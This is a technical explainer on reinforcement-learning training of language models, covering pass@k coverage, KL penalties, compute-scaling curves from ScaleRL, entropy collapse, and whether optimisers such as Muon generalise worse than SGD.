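If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.29%, 1,024 attempts will all fail about 5% of the time. At higher rates, at least one success is almost guaranteed. At 0.024%, all 1,024 attempts fail about 78% of the time. Coverage therefore depends on whether training moves problems across this narrow range of very low success rates, which average accuracy barely reflects.

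The conditions are sufficient for the result but not necessary. BoxNet apparently does not meet the second condition, because the trained Qwen model still failed on about half the questions after 1,024 attempts. The proofs also assume that the model represents the training problems in completely separate ways and that training continues to its limit. The theory is more useful for explaining how one method can produce both outcomes than for predicting which will occur on a given benchmark.

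### Counting strategies

To see whether real models change strategy in this way, Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base with a copy of it trained on mathematics, using 240 questions from six benchmarks. Each model answered every question 16 times. Another language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped the descriptions. Its input did not identify which model had written the answer or show whether the answer was correct.

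After training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two elements of a list that are at least a given distance apart. The base model used three strategies, but all 16 answers from the trained model used the most common of these, a binary search through sorted values.

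12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one question about finding nearby patterns in a text, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

The 12.7% probably overstates how much is new. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time, so a second batch of 16 answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first. The researchers would need to compare two such batches to tell how many of the 12.7% are due to training. The fall in the number of strategies is better supported, because it is based on the same number of usable answers per question from both models.

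### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from a reference model, usually the base model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. Cheng and colleagues show that without this penalty, their simplified policy ends up using only the valid strategy that was most likely at the start.

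This happens because a strategy that the model chooses more often is also reinforced more often. If two valid strategies have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the overall success rate is J, the logarithm of their ratio changes at the rate

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − J).

Strategies that start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 therefore move further apart until the model almost never uses the less common one. This doesn't reduce accuracy on that problem, since either strategy solves it, but it reduces coverage on other problems where only the less common strategy works.

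With the penalty, training on a single problem converges to probabilities proportional to π_ref · e^(R/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability for an answer and R is the answer's reward. The probability of every correct answer is multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio of 0.3 to 0.1 stays the same. The penalty also limits how much training can raise a low success rate. At β = 0.2, the odds of success rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, so a success rate of 0.1% can rise only to 13%.

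A reference reset removes this limit by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. In the example, a second stage of training raises the success rate from 13% to 96%. *ProRL* used resets, which may help explain how its long training kept making progress. But a reset also removes the pull towards the original model. A strategy that nearly disappeared before the reset is just as rare in the new reference, so the penalty no longer helps restore it. Resets also cannot help with a problem that no sampled answer ever solves, because there is still no reward to learn from.

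In practice, the penalty does not reliably protect coverage. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without it. At such a small β, the formula allows the odds of success to rise by a factor of e^1000, which is practically no limit. That explains why the penalty might fail to help, but not why coverage got worse. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

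### Does coverage at hundreds of attempts matter in use?

This distinction matters little to most users, because they ask each question once and RLVR usually raises pass@1. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical value. Extra correct answers are also of little use without a reliable way to identify them.

The base model's advantage can also take a lot of computation to obtain. In Cheng and colleagues' test on AIME 2024, the copy trained on mathematics still led at 256 attempts, 78.9% to 75.9%, and fell behind only at 1,024. At up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, 256 attempts can use more than four million tokens on one question.

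Coverage matters more when a program can check the answers and one success is valuable, as when searching for a security flaw. It also affects further training, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the model samples. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain a success only 1.6% of the time. A model that has lost coverage therefore has fewer problems to learn from, which may limit the next round of training.

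A fall in coverage may also point to a loss that ordinary users would notice. The base Qwen model solved the CodeContests problem about differences in 37% of its attempts, and the trained copy never solved it. A user with that problem would be worse off with the trained copy even on the first attempt, although average pass@1 on the benchmark rose by 12 points.

An operator who keeps both models can avoid part of the trade-off. If each of the two problems in the opening example gets ten attempts and a reliable checker identifies correct answers, the base model alone solves an expected 65% of the problems and the trained model alone solves 50%. If the trained model instead makes the first two attempts, and the base model makes the other eight when those fail, the expected share rises to 78%. The trained model quickly solves the problem it is good at, and the base model can still solve the other.

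## Does the training recipe that improves fastest reach the highest performance?

A training recipe is the set of choices made for a training run, such as the algorithm, batch size, token limit and numerical precision. Developers often try several recipes for a short time and keep the one with the best score. This picks the right recipe only if the early leader stays ahead. In the largest published comparison, many choices that sped up training did not lower final performance, but some recipes that improved slowly reached a higher final performance than faster ones.

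### Ceiling and compute efficiency

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a training run with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the training compute in GPU-hours (one processor working for one hour), R is the average success rate on held-out problems, and R₀ is that rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate that the run approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. At B = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute as reaching 10%, while at B = 2 it takes nine times as much. B and C_mid describe compute efficiency, and neither affects the ceiling.

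Suppose two recipes both start from a success rate of 0.20. Recipe 1 has A = 0.50, B = 2 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe 2 has A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 3,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The curves cross near 8,500 GPU-hours. A developer who compares the recipes at 2,000 GPU-hours will choose recipe 1, which leads by eight points. If the full run lasts 16,000 GPU-hours, recipe 1 will finish four points behind the other recipe, and at 100,000 it will finish nine points behind. Recipe 1 is still the better choice for a developer who has only 5,000 GPU-hours.

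Between 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, recipe 1 gains four points and recipe 2 gains seven, so even the short runs suggest that the ranking could change. Researchers can account for this difference by fitting a curve to each run instead of comparing only the latest scores.

### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing recipes in this way. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of mathematics problems, with 1,000 problems held out. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. The work had three stages:

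1. Starting from a baseline similar to GRPO, the researchers changed one choice at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They trained the stable variants for longer.
2. They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting the curve to the first half and checking it against the second.
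3. They tried ScaleRL with longer answers, larger batches, a larger model and programming problems. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is less regular. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so the researchers treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

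### Choices that raised the ceiling

Batch size and answer length give the clearest cases of slower training with a better result. The standard ScaleRL run used a batch of 768 answers per update and allowed about 14,000 tokens per answer. These are the fitted values for it and for four variants:

| Run | Ceiling A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
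| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

According to these fits, the standard run makes 90% of its gain in the first 8,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer answers makes only 34% of its gain in that time. If the starting success rate was between 0.2 and 0.4, the two curves cross between 28,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours. The recipe with the lower ceiling would therefore still look better in a trial of 16,000 GPU-hours. A tight token limit saves compute early in training but lowers quality later, much as a fixed token budget can leave a model unable to use a larger budget.

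The evidence on batch size comes from the largest batch, since the ceilings for 512 and 768 differ by less than the margin of error. That margin may also be too small. When the researchers varied the number of answers per problem at a fixed batch size, they considered the curves essentially unchanged, although the ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.610. The gain from the largest batch was 0.035, not much more than that 0.025 spread.

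The choice of loss function also affected the performance ceiling in the first stage. DAPO, like GRPO, clips each token separately, so the model learns nothing more from a token that reaches the limit. CISPO caps the weight of such a token but still lets the model learn from it, while GSPO applies the limit to the whole answer. CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling also depended on the clipping limit, rising as the researchers loosened it and then falling again.

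Numerical precision had a surprisingly large effect, with 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final calculation raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Reinforcement learning systems usually generate answers with one program and train on them with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The training program weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so a small error can change the ratio substantially for a rare token. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.0010 and the generating program gives it 0.0012, the ratio is 0.83 when it should be 1.

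*Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this mismatch in a 30-billion-parameter model. The mismatch grew during training, even though both programs received the same weights at every step. Correcting the training objective for it slowed its growth and improved validation scores. Stronger clipping of individual tokens made the mismatch grow faster, while clipping whole answers did not produce the same growth. This might help explain why DAPO did worse than GSPO, although Dong's team used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token and is more prone to instability. However, Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO sometimes broke down partway through a run, and on the larger model they could not rescue it by restarting from an earlier copy.

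### Choices that mainly changed efficiency

Asynchronous training can speed up improvement without lowering the performance ceiling. In the usual arrangement, some processors write a batch of answers and others then train on it, so each group spends time waiting. PipelineRL keeps both groups working and sends new weights to the processors writing answers as soon as the weights are ready, even in the middle of an answer. Because it reduced idle time, PipelineRL approached about the same ceiling much sooner.

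Three ways of normalising advantages also performed about equally well. (The earlier experiments in which this choice mattered used length penalties.) The researchers also tried replacing the instruction to finish, which interrupts long reasoning, with a length penalty. This did not improve the recipe, and it changed the ceiling by less than the margin of error. The penalty was mild and applied only to correct answers that ran past 12,000 tokens, so the result doesn't conflict with the losses that stronger penalties caused.

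The paper is inconsistent about two other choices, the data curriculum and the asynchronous method. Its abstract lists both among the details that mainly affect efficiency. But in the first stage, a curriculum that dropped any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time also raised the performance ceiling, and according to an appendix, the asynchronous method affects the ceiling too.

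The second stage suggests why such choices are hard to classify. When Khatri and colleagues reversed the choices in ScaleRL one at a time, the ceilings all stayed within the margin of error, even with the DAPO loss or the lower precision, which had mattered so much before. Going back to DAPO mainly made training less efficient, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. A change can therefore raise the ceiling of a weak recipe but not that of a strong one that already avoids the same problem. The precision fix became useful again with the larger model. The ceiling depends on the whole combination of choices, so a developer cannot assume that an improvement found in one recipe will carry over to another.

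Some recipes become unstable before their performance plateaus. The baseline did so after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were being cut off at the token limit. The fitted curve can only rise towards its plateau, A, so it cannot represent a run whose performance falls. The researchers recommend watching the share of cut-off answers as an early sign of instability.

### Entropy loss and early plateaus

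Training can also level off early because the policy concentrates its probability on a few choices and stops trying others. Researchers measure this with entropy,

H = −Σ p·ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. The usual figure for a model is the average over all the tokens it writes.

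Low entropy slows learning in two ways. The model rarely samples unusual approaches, so training has little chance to reward them. The updates also become smaller, as *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes for training without entropy control. In a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the update is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, about 25 times smaller.

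Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When nothing was done to preserve entropy, it fell sharply at the start and then approached zero, while performance rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

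They found that performance followed entropy according to

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each run. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and the formula gives a ceiling of b − a. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, performance is 0.34 at an entropy of 0.6, 0.43 at 0.3, and 0.50 at zero. Once entropy has fallen to 0.1, only two points of improvement remain, however long training continues.

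The two constants were enough to closely fit more than 200 measurements from a run, but this does not show that falling entropy causes the gains. Many simple curves would fit well when one quantity falls steadily as the other rises.

According to the theory behind the formula, entropy falls when training rewards actions that are already likely and rises when it rewards rare ones. Suppose a policy chooses action X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If training rewards X and raises its probability to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If it rewards Y and raises its probability to 0.15, entropy rises to 0.42. In the experiments, the actions with high advantages tended to be likely already, so entropy kept falling.

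Cui and colleagues therefore restricted updates on the tokens that contributed most to this effect. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, gives the average improvement over GRPO as 2.0% for a 7B model and 6.4% for a 32B model.

### Does entropy determine performance?

Later papers also find that an early collapse in entropy often accompanies a plateau, but they dispute that entropy determines performance. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) describes the same two stages in training, with performance rising rapidly as entropy falls and then leveling off. It also shows that part of the fall is useful. As entropy dropped, the model produced fewer badly formatted answers and less irrelevant text, and it mixed languages less.

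Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model has to lose entropy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped at first and then stayed near that level while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, so the model improved without a lasting loss of entropy. Without the bonus, accuracy rose sharply but soon levelled off at a lower value, and entropy collapse probably limited that run.

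They also measured the rank correlation between accuracy and entropy on seven benchmarks. If the formula held exactly, every correlation would be −1. The values ranged from −0.89 on LiveCodeBench to +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, and most were weak. Cui's team claims the formula only for runs without entropy control, but even for those runs, these results make it doubtful as a general guide to performance on other tasks.

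Khatri and colleagues found another exception to the argument by Cui's team that the model and the training data fix the relation between entropy and performance. Batch size changed that relation in Khatri's runs. Runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had almost the same entropy at each step, yet the larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks throughout.

Making the policy more random does not always help either. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares plain GRPO with a version that adds a constant bonus for entropy, and with its own method, which protects only some rare tokens. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. All three methods made one update per batch of answers.

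| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.6% | 57.4% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 23.3% | 50.4% |
| Protecting selected rare tokens | 52.5% | 60.2% |

Under plain GRPO, the model came to use words such as "wait" and "perhaps" mostly where it was already confident, so they rarely started a new line of reasoning. The entropy bonus did not correct this, and it led the model to pick more words that made no sense in context, such as "cost" and "fine". Huang's method uses probability to separate useful rare words from irrelevant ones. It ignores any token less than 2% as likely as the most likely one, on the assumption that such tokens are noise. When one of the remaining rare tokens appears in a wrong answer, a penalty stops training from pushing its probability towards zero. With this protection, the 32B model trained stably for 3,000 steps and 81,204 GPU-hours.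 The researchers tried only one size of entropy bonus in this comparison, so a smaller or adaptive one, like the one Jin and colleagues used, might have done better.

Reusing each batch less often helped the 14B model about as much as controlling entropy. Plain GRPO scored 51.1% with eight updates per batch and 57.4% with one, while Cui's entropy-control method scored 57.3% with eight. Jin and colleagues also found that more updates per batch raised rewards further on the training problems, but average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than 1%, and pass@64 fell. Judging these recipes by training reward would therefore have favoured the ones that reused their data most.

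*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to similar conflicts in the literature, where some methods improve results by raising entropy and others by lowering it. Low entropy can be a sign that a run is about to stop improving, but a recipe that keeps entropy high may still be poor.

### How far ahead the curves predict

A ceiling is an extrapolation, and its reliability depends on how much of the curve the run has already covered. While C is far below C_mid, the curve is approximately

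R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B.

The ratio (A − R₀)/C_mid^B can then be estimated from the data, but its numerator and denominator cannot be estimated separately. Recipe 2 in the example had A = 0.60 and C_mid = 3,000. A third recipe with A = 0.80, C_mid = 4,500 and the same B would score almost the same after 300 GPU-hours, at 0.238 compared with 0.236 for Recipe 2. The two would be about one point apart after 1,000 GPU-hours and 17 points apart after 50,000. The ceiling can be estimated from a short run only once the run's progress has started to slow.

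The estimated ceiling of the 100,000 GPU-hour run passes this test easily, because the run had made about 98% of its predicted gain by the end. The estimate of 0.645 is therefore close to a direct observation. The first-stage estimates, including the rise in the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with higher precision, are less certain because they come from runs of only a few thousand GPU-hours.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same data from the long run. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, or perfect accuracy, when they used the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 0.74 when they left out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

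Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a log-linear law,

R(C) = R₀ + k·log(C/C_ref),

where k and C_ref are fitted constants. This law adds the same amount of performance every time compute doubles. It has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for a success rate, which cannot exceed 1.

The two laws are hard to tell apart over a short range because a sigmoid plotted against the logarithm of compute is almost a straight line near the middle of its rise. Recipe 2 reaches 0.40 at 3,000 GPU-hours. A log-linear law with the same value and slope at that point predicts 0.469 at 6,000 GPU-hours, while the sigmoid predicts 0.467. At 48,000, the log-linear law predicts 0.68 and the sigmoid predicts 0.58.

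Cheng's team fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two training runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and programming. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both laws fitted the early data very well, so the researchers could not have told from those fits which law each run would later follow. After step 200, the mathematics run followed the log-linear law more closely, while the other began to level off as the sigmoid predicted.

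They prove that, in a simplified model where training shifts probability towards valid strategies, each law is a good approximation over a limited range of progress. This explains why both laws can fit and supports using either for short-range prediction, but it gives no reason to trust the ceiling of a sigmoid fitted to a small part of the curve.

Most of the successful predictions so far have been for runs with about twice the compute of the trial. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated from 8,000 GPU-hours to 16,000 and from 50,000 to 100,000. With the larger model, they extrapolated somewhat further, from 16,000 to 45,000. None of these tests shows that a trial of 1,000 GPU-hours can rank recipes for a run of 100,000.

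The predictions are also less reliable for problems unlike those used in training. In Cheng's experiments, they held up well for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but results on individual programming and planning benchmarks varied much more. Khatri's team fitted its curves to the average success rate on held-out problems, mostly in mathematics, from the same collection as the training problems. That average can rise while coverage falls. Each fitted ceiling applies to one model and one set of training data.

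A model can also stop improving on outside benchmarks while its score on those held-out problems, which was used to fit the curves, keeps rising. This happened early in Khatri's runs with smaller batches.

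## Do optimisers that lower the loss faster find worse solutions?

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Other optimisers modify this step so that the loss falls sooner. On several small tasks, a faster optimiser fitted the training data as well as gradient descent but failed on new data where gradient descent succeeded. On other tasks, the faster optimiser generalised better. The result depends largely on whether the weaker patterns in the data are useful or misleading.

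### Equal losses, different solutions

A large network can usually fit its training data with many settings of its weights, and the optimiser affects which one it reaches. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and the target 5. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 gives zero loss. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input and stops at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1. Sign descent, a simplified form of the optimiser Adam, changes both weights by the same amount at each step and stops at w₁ = w₂ ≈ 1.67.

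Now suppose that x₁ is a real feature, while x₂ accompanied it in training by coincidence and is zero in use. The right answer is still 5. The model trained by gradient descent predicts 4, and the one trained by sign descent predicts 3.33. If x₂ had been 4 in training, the gradient descent model would have relied on it more and would predict only 1 in use, against 1.67 for sign descent. Both optimisers reach zero training loss in both cases, and the strength of the misleading feature determines which generalises better.

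### The dispute over adaptive methods and batch size

Adaptive methods such as Adam give every weight its own step size, based on its recent gradients. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, compared them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. The adaptive methods often made faster progress early in training but did worse on test data, even when they fitted the training data as well or better. Wilson's team also built a classification problem where gradient descent makes no errors on new data, while adaptive methods do barely better than guessing.

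Large batches give less noisy gradients and let many processors share the work, but in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016) found that networks trained with them did worse on test data than networks trained with small batches. They proposed that large batches lead to sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, while the noise in small batches moves the weights to flatter minima.

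Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train Faster, Generalize Better*, gave a reason to expect the opposite. They asked how much a trained model could change if someone replaced one of its n training examples. For SGD with small enough steps on a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, they proved that the expected gap between training and test loss is at most

(2L²/n)·Σαₜ,

where αₜ is the learning rate, or step size, at step t, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. Halving the number of steps at a fixed learning rate halves the bound, because the weights have less opportunity to adapt to individual examples. The bound compares short and long runs of SGD. It doesn't imply that a different optimiser will generalise better because it needs fewer steps, so it is compatible with what Wilson and Keskar found.

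Later researchers attributed much of the disagreement to tuning. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, tuned settings separately for each batch size and found no evidence that large batches harm test performance. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, found that thoroughly tuned adaptive methods never did worse than SGD with momentum, which adds a fading total of past gradients to each step. Adam behaves almost exactly like SGD with momentum when one of its settings is large enough, so a search that includes such values should do at least about as well. These results weaken the general case against fast optimisers but leave open whether particular update rules favour particular solutions.

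### How Muon updates the weights

The main current example is Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It became popular after it trained a small GPT-style model much faster than other optimisers. Moonshot AI used a variant to train Kimi K2, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon.

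Adam and SGD treat a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers, while Muon treats them as a matrix. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, one update has four steps:

1. Muon adds the new gradient to a fading total of earlier ones, B ← μB + G, where μ is a constant below 1.
2. It splits B into components, B = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each component links one direction in the layer's input (vᵢ) to one direction in its output (uᵢ), and the singular value sᵢ gives its strength.
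3. It sets every non-zero strength to 1, which leaves O = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ.
4. It changes the weights by W ← W − ηO, where η is the learning rate.

An exact decomposition at every training step would take too long, so Muon approximates steps 2 and 3 with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. If B has components of strengths 4 and 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, SGD with momentum moves the weights by 0.4 along the stronger component and 0.1 along the weaker one, while Muon moves them by 0.1 along both.

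### Learning components in turn or together

Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a simplified Muon that has no momentum and uses the exact decomposition. Their network consists of two linear layers and has to learn a target matrix made up of components with different strengths s. Let σ be the amount of a component that the network has learned, starting close to zero. Under gradient descent,

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

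While σ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the component hardly changes for a long time and then rises quickly to s. Reaching s takes time roughly proportional to 1/s. Under simplified Muon, each layer's part of the component grows at a constant rate. σ is the product of the two parts, so σ = t² until it reaches s at time √s.

Take two components with s = 4 and s = 1. Gradient descent needs about four times as long for the weaker one. If both start at 0.001, the stronger component is 99% learned when the weaker one has reached only 2% of its final strength, so for a while the network uses a single component. Simplified Muon brings both to 1 at t = 1, which completes the weaker component and leaves the stronger one at a quarter of its strength. The stronger one is complete at t = 2. (The two methods measure time in different units, so only the order of learning can be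 compared.)

Gradient descent therefore passes through a series of simple solutions, adding one component at a time, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. The loss stalls before each new component appears, and simplified Muon is faster because it avoids these stalls. The paper argues that learning in stages helps, because a network limited to few components is more likely to find structure that its training examples share. It proves a similar result for a simplified transformer, in which gradient descent trains the attention heads (the parts that let a token draw on earlier ones) one after another, while simplified Muon trains them all together.

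In the two-layer linear network, both methods eventually reach the same solution, so the order of learning matters only if training stops early. A faster optimiser can find a worse solution even after full training only if the task has more than one way to fit the training data.

### Digits with a misleading pixel

For one such task, Dragutinović's team trained a small image network on handwritten digits and added one bright pixel to every image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so the network could identify the digit from its shape, the pixel or both. They then tested the network on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in a different digit's position.

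The network relied on shape alone for longer with SGD than with full Muon before it started using the pixel. At the end of training, when shape and pixel disagreed, the SGD network followed the shape more often and the Muon network followed the pixel. A simple classifier attached to the last hidden layer could recover either feature from either network, so both networks had learned both features and differed in how strongly each one influenced the answer.

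SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel used in training was faint, but a lower one when it was bright enough. SGD favours the stronger feature, which helps when that feature is the shape and hurts when it is the pixel. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel and the researchers tested on images where the shape and the pixel conflicted. These are peak accuracies, so a developer would need test images without the misleading pixel to know when to stop training.

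Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) had reported a clear advantage for Muon on a similar task in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. In their training set, each digit appeared in its usual colour 99% of the time. All the optimisers did well on digits in their usual colours, but Muon did better than the rest on digits in other colours, especially early in training. Colour was the dominant feature in these images, so the result agrees with what Dragutinović's team found for a bright pixel.

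### Generalising to unseen pairings

The routing task tests whether a network learns one solution for several problems that can share it. Seven input domains each represent the numbers 1 to 4 with their own set of vectors, much as text and images can represent the same object differently. For each number, the network must produce a particular output vector through one of seven output domains. Each domain has its own layer, but all the domains share a hidden layer. Training pairs each input domain with only two output domains, so it covers 14 of the 49 possible pairings.

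The networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave the right outputs for the other 35. Its shared layer had about four effective components, matching the underlying task. The shared layer of the simplified Muon network had considerably more, which suggests that this network had memorised the pairings separately.

Under gradient descent, a pathway that serves many pairings receives a gradient from each, so it grows faster than a pathway that serves only one. It can then solve the whole task before the separate pathways develop. Simplified Muon removes this advantage by taking an equal step along every component. The experiment did not include full Muon, whose momentum and approximate decomposition could change the result.

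### The same failure in a small transformer

Dragutinović and colleagues used full Muon to train a two-layer transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers. A skip of 3, for example, gives the sequence 1, 4, 7, 2. They trained the model on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested whether it could also count in skips of −2. With SGD, the model learned −2 nearly as well as 2. With Muon, it did poorly on −2, and Adam seems to have failed in the same way.

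SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. It also disappeared when they added feed-forward layers or layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Language models normally use all three, so the result gives little reason to expect SGD to generalise better in a real one. Introducing the skips gradually did not help Muon. Activating parts of the network in stages helped AdamW, a version of Adam, though the benefit varied greatly with the learning rate.

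The paper's evidence of harm all comes from small tasks, with runs that took minutes on a single GPU. The paper says it does not answer the question for large models. It also notes that developers do not yet know how to train large models stably with SGD, so SGD is not a practical alternative. The nearest evidence from a language model is a concurrent study, cited in the paper, which found that GPT-2 memorised more when trained with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

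### Rare facts and small groups

Learning weak components early helps when they represent something rare but true. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few appeared very often in the training data, and most appeared rarely. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the common ones. SGD performed poorly on the rare ones, Adam did better, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

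The proposed explanation relies on the same property of Muon that caused trouble in the routing task. If a layer stores each fact as a separate component, common facts produce strong components in the gradient and rare facts produce weak ones, but Muon takes a step of the same size for both. In simulations with 100 facts, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) likewise found that Muon learned common and rare facts more evenly than gradient descent.

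Wang's team tested the explanation by using Muon for some parts of a language model and Adam for the rest. Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores facts mainly in its feed-forward layers and in the attention matrices that carry content from one token to another. The query and key matrices only determine which tokens receive attention. The table gives the loss on held-out web text after 10,000 steps for one version of the model.

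| Parts trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None (all Adam) | 3.92 |
| Query and key matrices | 3.89 |
| Feed-forward layers and content-carrying attention matrices | 3.59 |
| All of these | 3.57 |

Using Muon only where the model is thought to store facts gave about 94% of the full improvement. This supports the explanation but doesn't directly show that the improvement came from rare facts.

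Muon's advantage over Adam is less consistent on other uneven data. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained small transformers on simple stories, Muon learned both common and rare tokens sooner than Adam or SGD. They also fine-tuned existing models on two datasets with misleading cues. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "not" often accompany a contradiction. In CelebA, a set of photographs, gender is a misleading cue to hair colour. On the group where each model did worst, Muon beat SGD in both datasets. Adam was slightly better than Muon on MultiNLI, and Muon roughly matched Adam on CelebA after enough training.

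Some of Muon's lead on rare classes is only a gain in speed. Vasudeva's team proved that, in a simple linear model, a simplified version of Muon steadily extends its lead over gradient descent on the rarest class until it has fitted that class. Gradient descent eventually reaches the same solution. A developer who knows which groups are rare can also give their examples more weight in the loss. In the team's experiments, this weighting balanced learning across groups more than Muon did, but Muon doesn't require information about the groups.

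### Tuned optimisers in language-model pretraining

Muon speeds up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, but by less than early reports suggested. Several papers had claimed that new optimisers were up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each optimiser separately. It found that a widely used AdamW baseline was so poorly tuned that changing its learning rate alone could make it twice as fast.

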